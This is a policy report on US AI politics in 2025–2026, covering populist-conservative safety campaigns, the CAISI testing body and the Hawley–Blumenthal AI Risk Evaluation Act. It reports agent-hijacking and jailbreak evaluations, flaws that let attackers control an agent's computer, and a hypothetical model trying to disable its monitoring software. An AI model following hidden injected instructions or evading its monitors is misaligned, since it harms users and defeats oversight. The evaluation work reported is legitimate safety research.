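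People can hold all these views without believing that AI might escape human control. Many of the objections are to AI that works as its makers intend, such as a program that does an accountant's job well enough to put the accountant out of work. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on.

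The two sets of concerns overlap most on superintelligence, which would threaten jobs, offend Allen's religious beliefs and create the danger that safety groups fear most. They overlap less on ordinary safety rules, because a published safety framework does not help someone who has lost a job. Blocking a data centre also does not make any particular model safer.

### What the leaders and groups want

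Josh Hawley has proposed the most legislation. Mitchell reports that, besides his chatbot bill and his bipartisan bill on federal testing, Hawley has introduced one to ban trade with China in AI technology and American investment in Chinese AI. Marsha Blackburn wants a single set of federal AI rules with protections for children, artists and conservatives. She named her proposal the Trump America AI Act and says Trump asked her to introduce it.

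A single federal rulebook for AI fits poorly with the views of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. He objected to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. A week before that order, he had proposed a state AI bill of rights, with parental controls on children's use of chatbots and limits on data centres.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, at first asked mainly for a say in federal policy. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology work, proposed a federal working group on technology and the family, and a council to connect religious Americans with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Neither proposal would have regulated AI models, but Toscano later signed the letter asking for mandatory testing.

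The Alliance for Secure AI is closer to a conventional safety group and campaigns on both present harms and existential risk. It reaches an audience through churches that other safety groups rarely reach. The Miami Herald reported that a pastor in Austin heard about a marriage damaged by an AI companion and then held an hour-long discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance's sister organisation.

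Humans First has changed its demands several times. In March 2026 it mainly asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. By summer it was organising protests against data centres, and in October it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026).

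### From the moratorium to the superintelligence statement

Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Woolf that Hawley had been among the first lawmakers who wanted the moratorium removed. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025, which ended the campaign against it before the allies had to agree on any other issue.

The National Conservatism conference in Washington that September showed that they might disagree about many other things. Hawley called for the government to inspect frontier systems, as safety groups wanted. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico who worries about extinction from AI, also warned that mass unemployment would lead to a kind of communism based on universal basic income. Others at the conference complained about sexualised chatbots, the effect of AI on students' minds, and technology executives they saw as having no loyalty to the nation.

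Some people in the AI safety community doubted that this was a basis for an alliance. They pointed out that most of the complaints concerned how people use AI rather than how companies build the most powerful systems. They also thought nationalists were unlikely to support the international controls that a lasting halt would need, and suspected that some critics would lose interest if chatbots' answers started to favor their side in cultural disputes. Others replied that allies do not have to agree about everything, and that they would welcome anyone who opposed building superintelligence, whatever the reason.

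The Future of Life Institute took the second view. On 22 October 2025 it published a short Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

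A ban suited this coalition better than most safety rules would have, because signatories could support it for different reasons. But the statement did not specify which agency would enforce the ban or who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. Signing it therefore did not commit anyone to a particular bill, and the statement is stronger evidence that the signatories all opposed superintelligence than that they could agree on a law.

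The coalition was more effective when it again had something to oppose. During the second attempt at preemption, Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, predicted in NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* that there would be more "horseshoe" coalitions of populists, social conservatives and centre-left critics of technology companies. Pressure from Trump's base also led the White House to revise an executive order in 2025, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which summarised Washington Post reporting. This was presumably the December order against state AI laws, which exempted child safety.

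### The May 2026 letter

Humans First sent its letter to Trump on 15 May 2026. Around three dozen church leaders signed it, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reported that Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser, Toscano and Miller also signed, along with Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

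The letter warned of threats to children and workers, but its main argument was about security. It compared nuclear systems and aircraft, which the government already controls, with frontier models that could help people design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure. It asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before deployment. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reported that even the officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval.

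By then the White House had been working on an order for weeks. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), officials were already considering safety reviews of new models on 4 May, and one source said part of the work began before the release of Mythos. The draft would have let companies voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

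Trump planned to sign the AI executive order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had telephoned Trump to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

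On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order. It shortened the review period to at most 30 days and created no licensing or approval requirement, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Kremer still claimed the order as a win.

The letter probably did little to bring about the executive order. Officials had begun work on the order earlier, in response to Mythos, and its text became weaker after the letter arrived. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes the order's revival to Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, working with Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

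The letter may have made it harder to abandon the order altogether. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* attributes the White House's change of tone to Mythos and the approaching midterms, and cites Bannon's faction as a sign of public discontent. Wiles had reason to worry about that discontent, but there is no direct evidence that the letter influenced her.

The administration later came closer to what the letter had asked for. Besides the restriction that took Fable 5 off the market, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter had asked for a regular system of testing and approval, but officials made those decisions with few published rules.

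### The astroturfing charge

In March 2026 the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign by wealthy interests as a spontaneous grassroots movement. He argued in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, had created the group to promote AI regulation to the right. Sacks, then still at the White House, shared the article in a post that received more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

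Oliver Zhang, managing director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026. The Center helped set up the group and gave it a loan, which the group promised to repay from donations. The Center had received more than $10.5 million from Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaker, between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving.

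This does not establish that Moskovitz paid for Humans First. Kremer says the group has taken no money from him, that he had not given to the Center for several years, and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. But the separation is less significant because the group had still not repaid the loan from its parent by August. Kremer would not disclose the amount, and the group did not answer a question about other funders.

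Critics have also cited much larger figures. The Washington Examiner reported that the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total covers political causes, grants and lobbying of many kinds, so it provides almost no evidence of who funds Humans First.

The charge is weaker where it questions the sincerity of the group's supporters. Allen was summarising his views as "Humans First" in May 2025, before he discussed founding a group with the Center that summer. He told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." Schachtel accepts that Bannon and Beck may sincerely distrust AI, and argues that the organisers "harvested" their views. But most campaigns find people who already agree and help them organise.

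Kremer is harder to judge because she is newer to the subject. Steinhauser recommended her to the Center for her skill at mobilising people. Kremer says that a year earlier she would not have believed she would be doing this work. She denies that money influenced her and says she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months before.

Transformer also described a July protest in New Jersey that Humans First co-hosted. More than 30 people marched through smoke and heavy rain against a planned data centre, and those the reporter met knew little about the group beyond its name. The local organiser learned only that day of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally. The protesters' opposition to the data centre was clearly genuine, but they may have had no view on frontier models.

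Donors from the AI safety world also support other groups on the right. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 2026 grants to Bodach's think tank of $254,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $785,000 from Moskovitz. These grants are public, so it is hard to call them a secret operation. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, has written that a conservative group isn't inherently wrong to accept liberal money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. But he becomes suspicious when such groups move quickly to the left.

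Calling Humans First a "front" is therefore too strong, but a safety organisation did create it and pay its first bills. Publishing the size of the loan and the names of its main donors would answer much of the criticism.

### What the alliance risks

Many populist leaders are trying to influence Trump while remaining loyal to him. Their loyalty gives them access that a former Democratic congressman such as ARI's Brad Carson lacks, but it also makes them reluctant to treat Trump as an opponent. Kremer told the Washington Post that the campaign was "really not about President Trump". Her group had asked for mandatory approval but claimed victory when he signed a voluntary programme. Allies who settle for voluntary measures may not help much when safety groups press for binding rules.

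Humans First has also been unstable as an organisation. It began with separate left and right coalitions, but in April, about a month after its public launch, it rebranded as a purely conservative group. Allen left because he wanted a movement outside the parties. Alexander McCoy, who had led the left coalition, helped turn that coalition into a separate organisation and then left as well.

Kremer says the two sides spoke to their supporters too differently to work under one name. In Transformer's view, the astroturfing charge also played a significant part, because Sacks and Marc Andreessen had influence with the president and Trump distrusts groups friendly with Democrats. If so, the change did not satisfy the critics. In July, Schmad (2026) reported in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned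 activists for its protests.

Progressives have their own objections. Before the New Jersey protest, several wrote to the organiser to say they feared that Humans First also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. Spitfire News criticised one of the group's organisers for praising Blackburn's AI framework, because Blackburn had suggested that her online safety bill would protect children from becoming transgender. The October platform includes visa restrictions, which will not reassure these critics.

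Some on the left consider the alliance worth the discomfort. Carson has compared it to the French resistance, in which ideological opponents fought a common enemy. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, Bannon and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, agreed to appear at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to Curi's *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (2026). A one-day joint appearance requires less cooperation than sharing staff, donors and a list of demands, which Humans First managed only briefly.

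The choice of leaders also affects how each party sees AI safety. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. The comparison was meant to frighten pro-business Republicans, and Kremer's role in the January 6 rally gives Democrats a reason to keep their distance too. Voters are less divided, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in a 2025 Pew poll more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

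Even after Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, safety bills will need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Populists could help with both, but most of the Republican candidates whom AI safety donors supported lost in November, so the party's other members have little electoral reason to join the populists.

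## Keeping a federal AI testing body: from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The approval system that Trump's populist allies requested in May 2026 would need officials who know how to test frontier models. The federal government already had a small group of them at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Safety groups had campaigned to secure CAISI's future since shortly before the 2024 election.

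### The institute and its weaknesses

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its staff wrote guidance for developers on managing the risk of misuse and tested some frontier models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked against Claude in most cases.

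The institute depended on such agreements because no law gave it the right to see a model. Biden's order required developers to report the results of their own tests, but not to let officials run tests themselves. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles, publish the data and set national standards. Regulators can buy a car from a dealer, whereas an unreleased model exists only on computers its developer controls.

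Developers had their own reasons to cooperate. Government scientists know things about weapons that companies cannot legally learn, and a company can point to government testing of its model when critics accuse it of carelessness.

The institute was vulnerable when Trump took office. No statute had established it, so the commerce secretary could close or reshape it without asking Congress. It had only a small budget, no more than $10 million from Congress for 2024. Its name and origins also tied it to the Biden order that Republicans had promised to repeal.

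### Losses and a new name in 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. None of its staff joined Vance's delegation to the Paris summit that month. Press reports then said that NIST planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, recent hires who have the least job protection of federal workers. Many of the institute's staff were on probation because it was barely a year old. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, but the threat gave experts who could earn more in industry a reason to leave.

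In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also gave CAISI new tasks, including assessing rival countries' AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Action Plan, released a month later, directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

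Much of the AI Safety Institute's work continued at CAISI, which stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary agreements, and still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick had dropped the broader idea of safety, but these were the tests that groups concerned with catastrophic risk valued most.

### Why companies and Republicans wanted it

The campaign to protect the institute began before the election. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including leading AI developers, signed a letter asking congressional leaders to establish the institute in law by the end of the year. ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised the letter. The signatories warned that other countries were setting up similar bodies and might write the standards first. Congress did not act, but the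 letter put on record the support of companies whose models the institute tested.

The signatories had different motives. For a developer, one expert office in Washington is easier to deal with than several agencies asking overlapping questions, and developers can cite voluntary federal testing as an argument against compulsory testing by states. Safety groups wanted the government to employ people who understood frontier models in case it later decided to regulate them.

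Republicans could accept the institute because it regulated nobody. Even a president who opposed regulation would need the information on weapons risks and foreign models that ARI had stressed to the White House. Companies that sell testing also had a commercial interest in keeping the institute. Scale AI, which builds evaluations for governments and businesses, announced a research partnership with it in February 2025, when the institute's future looked worst. Scale now hopes to build tests "across any domains that they care about", its policy head told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

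### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known work concerns models that Chinese companies release with open weights, which anyone can download. It can test these without the developers' permission.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. Part of the study tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests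 when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Results like these gave him a reason to value CAISI, but also a temptation to use it for advertising.

The next major evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, was less convenient for American companies. CAISI found that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from school testing. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

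p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or about a 93% chance.

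On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. V4 scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but only 44% against 78% on CAISI's private programming test. This is a good argument for a government tester with its own questions. The eight-month figure still depends partly on judgement, because CAISI weighted five subjects equally and different weights could produce a different gap.

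CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, evaluated a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared in June. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, so these results show only how easily someone can misuse the model by prompting it.

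A few weeks later, GLM-5.2 had lost its lead in cyber ability to another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result probably overstates what the model could do against a well-protected company.

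In October, CAISI's partnership with Scale produced its first benchmark, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. It did not find the pattern it expected, which was that models would refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly.

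### Turnover and silence in 2026

CAISI was much less successful at keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. ABC News reported that Fall resigned, while Khanna (2026), a California Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had ousted him. NIST's head has since also been CAISI's acting director.

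In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests and research related to national security, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements, without explanation.

In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. On 26 June Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that its research helped American developers of models and benchmarks to compete (Budd, 2026; Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna's August letter to the Commerce Department put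 more weight on the risks from Chinese models.

CAISI still published evaluations of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the halt. Khanna complained that it was also withholding findings on how Chinese models manipulate content, which does not fit the possible explanation that officials wanted to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models while withholding findings about American ones. In November ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

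By October the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that political appointees might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money.

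The federal AI testing body needed money. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2024, and a stopgap law for 2025 mostly carried over the previous year's funding. In November 2026 the allocation was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British equivalent. Over the same period, evaluations had become far more demanding because testers now had to run agents through long tasks instead of mainly asking chatbots questions. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to increase the body's funding.

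### The June 2026 order

CAISI's defenders had relied on national security arguments, which could equally justify giving its work to a security agency. After the Mythos announcement, Trump gave some of that work to a security agency in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026).

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a voluntary review. They had to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold, and the NSA's director decides.

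If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure and others can strengthen their defences early. The public may get the model later. No developer has to take part.

The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the agencies designing the review to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but it does not name Commerce among those the NSA's director must consult about whether a model is covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the reviews might build on CAISI's existing tests, and Reuters reported in October that CAISI had a role in the administration's testing framework. But some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work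 that CAISI was already doing.

In principle, the two bodies can divide the work by subject. The order covers only cyber abilities, so CAISI remains responsible, under its own agreements, for testing whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons. For cyberattacks, the NSA has classified knowledge and experienced hackers that a standards agency cannot match. The drawback is secrecy. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to release key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration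 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) called the voluntary review a workable starting point. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Iris Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposed that federally funded research centres assess the tests independently. These centres already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers. Under her plan, NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The plan would add time and expense, but it would allow outside scrutiny without making the tests public.

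### Ways to make CAISI permanent

Congress can keep CAISI running by naming it in each year's spending bill, but its funding then depends on an annual negotiation. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced with two other senators in April 2024, would have gone further by establishing the institute by statute within NIST, while keeping its work with companies voluntary. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July. In September the House Science Committee approved a similar bill by Jay Obernolte, who called the body a center for "AI advancement and reliability". He left out the word "safety" nine months before Lutnick removed it from the institute's name. Both bills lapsed at the end of the session.

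Either bill would have stopped a commerce secretary from abolishing the institute, but might not have prevented the troubles of 2026. An administration can still leave a statutory office without a permanent director, withhold its reports or give its most important work to another agency. To prevent this, Congress would also have to require publication, with exceptions for security, and specify CAISI's role in any federal review.

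The Great American AI Act, the House draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is much more ambitious. It would make CAISI a statutory body outside NIST and authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times its present allocation and somewhat more than the British institute receives. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. CAISI would also enforce new federal rules on transparency and incident reporting and oversee the companies that audit frontier developers.

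The best argument for a large budget increase is Bullock's, that the federal government should build expertise before an emergency. He thinks serious regulation may become necessary within ten years, and possibly within two. On this view, the staff would be worth having even if the first rules were weak. But his argument supports a bigger budget more clearly than any particular set of powers, since Congress could pay for more testers without making them regulators.

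### Tester or regulator

Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has "little influence over real outcomes", although American companies build the best models. CAISI cannot insist on testing a model, delay its release or make a developer fix a problem. A voluntary arrangement is most likely to fail when testing matters most, because a company with an alarming model and a rival close behind has the strongest reason to skip the test.

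Even so, CAISI's tests have sometimes led to product changes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the computer the agent was using about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But a company has its own interest in fixing a flaw that could harm its customers. CAISI has less influence when the remedy is to delay a profitable model or make it less useful.

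Those who want CAISI to remain a tester reply that it would lose companies' trust if it had enforcement powers. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains good evidence that this trust is valuable. To compare the models' full abilities, CAISI used non-public versions of Mythos, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. A developer might hesitate to provide such a version, and its engineers might hesitate to explain it, if the same agency could later use the results to fine the company.

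A law could require access, so cooperation would not depend entirely on goodwill, but a company could still comply by handing over the model and volunteering nothing about its weaknesses. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration enforces safety rules, but NASA collects pilots' confidential reports of mistakes, because pilots are more willing to confide in an agency that cannot punish them. Congress could similarly leave CAISI in NIST as a tester and give enforcement to another office. This would protect the exchange of technical information, although companies would also need limits on what CAISI could pass on.

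The Great American AI Act instead combines the two roles in one body. Bullock notes that CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but says it is unclear what would happen if the auditor judged the company's safeguards inadequate. Under the bill as drafted, CAISI could therefore lose some of the companies' goodwill without clearly gaining the power to make them fix a dangerous model.

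## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and other bipartisan risk bills in the 119th Congress

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed California's SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme and forbid them to release a model if they did not. The White House was then warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, as Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* noted.

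### What S. 2938 would require

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws use the same threshold, and the bill misses the same frontier models they do. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Such a resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president like any bill, so officials could not quickly lower the threshold if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

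The duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. The bill has no revenue test, so a start-up would have the same duties as Google. A company that adapted another developer's open-weight model might also have them, because the bill does not specify how much modification is substantial.

S. 2938 would require each developer to take part in the programme and give the Energy Department whatever it needed on request. That could include the system's code, training data and model weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training, so officials could obtain a copy of the model itself. The three state frontier laws mostly make companies describe their models and precautions, and none requires anything comparable.

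Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these two duties. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the developer access to the system, whether by selling it, offering it online or publishing its weights. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. Illinois's highest fine, $3 million for a repeat violation, would equal three days at that minimum rate.

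The department would have 90 days after enactment to start testing. It would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving a system's operators or trying to get around their oversight. It also covers serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. The programme would have to use jailbreaks at least as strong as those expected in the real world, and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent testers.

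Some of these definitions are loose. Loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would include a chatbot that gives a long answer when a user asks for a short one. Damage to the labour market is important, but a red team cannot find it by attacking a model in a laboratory. It may be on the list because Hawley has often warned about lost jobs.

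Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. In it, the secretary would recommend standards, certification and licensing, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether the country needed a new agency. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

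### One model, from first contact to release

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it on 1 June. The bill does not require the company to tell anyone the model exists. But it would break the law by releasing the model without taking part in the programme, so it contacts the Energy Department on 1 March.

The company gives the department the weights, the code and a description of the training data, as requested. Government red teams then try to make the model help with a cyberattack, and other testers run it as an agent in simulated workplaces. In 4 of 50 simulations, the model tries to switch off its monitoring software, which counts as both scheming and loss of control. On 15 May, the department gives the company a formal report that describes the behaviour and recommends stronger containment.

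As written, the bill would let the company ignore the recommendation and release the model on 1 June, because the company has taken part and handed over what the department requested, and no test result would bar a release. Several publications described the bill as though some results would. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria", but the bill contains none.

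A slow test might be a bigger obstacle to releasing a model than a bad result. The bill gives the department no deadline for finishing an evaluation and does not define "participate". If the testers needed until 30 August, the company could argue that it was already participating and release the model in June. The department could reply that participation lasts until the tests are over. If a court agreed with the department, the company would owe at least $90 million for the 90 days in between.

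The bill also does not specify whether models already on the market would have to go through the programme, whether an updated version would need new tests, or how a company could challenge a demand for information. It sets no separate starting date for the ban, so a company ready to release a model the week after enactment would have to join a programme that might not exist for another three months.

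S. 2938 would have the government assess a model's risk but let the developer decide whether to release it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but it left developers to judge that risk themselves.

### Why the Energy Department?

The bill does not explain why it gives the programme to the Energy Department, but the department has some advantages. Its national laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ many scientists with security clearances. They could test whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon without relying on another agency for the right answers. They also have experience guarding secrets, which matters if the government will hold copies of the most valuable models.

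The bill's first drawback is its lack of new funding, which Patrick Coyle of the blog Chemical Facility Security News noted in *S 2938 Introduced* (2025). A 2024 bill for a broader AI programme at the department, including risk evaluation, would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, but it lapsed. Under S. 2938, the laboratories would have to pay for large-scale tests out of their existing budgets, or Congress would have to find the money later.

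The choice would also divide the government's expertise. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, already had agreements with developers and staff who knew their models, but the bill gives it no role. The National Security Agency has had its own testing programme since June 2026, so a developer could face three federal testers if the bill passed.

Classified testing also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made this argument for the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Jay Obernolte. She said it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). S. 2938 requires a yearly plan for Congress that summarises the test results, but it does not specify how much the public would see.

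### What supporters and critics said

Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed S. 2938 as soon as it appeared. In MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said Congress had spent much of the past year debating whether to eliminate rules for the industry, and he welcomed a bipartisan attempt to write some. He also argued that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress had to take oversight seriously. The press statement did not discuss the bill's missing deadlines or its lack of a standard for release.

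The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that has warned for many years about extinction from superintelligence. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from its technical governance team, praised the bill's focus on loss of control, weapons and scheming. The post treated the bill's mention of nationalisation as a sign that the senators were serious about superintelligence. It also valued the precedent of imposing costs on AI development when necessary, "even small ones".

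The MIRI author's main criticism was that the bill applies too late. A developer would not have to disclose anything before it began training a model or used one internally, although a superintelligent system could be dangerous before any customer had access to it. This criticism is mostly right. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who has taken steps to start a training run, so the department could perhaps demand information at that stage. But it would first have to find out about the run, and the bill does not require developers to report training runs. The rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden would have required such reports.

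The criticism grew stronger in July 2026, when a test by OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. S. 2938 would not have stopped the test, because a bar on deployment does not cover a company's own tests of a model.

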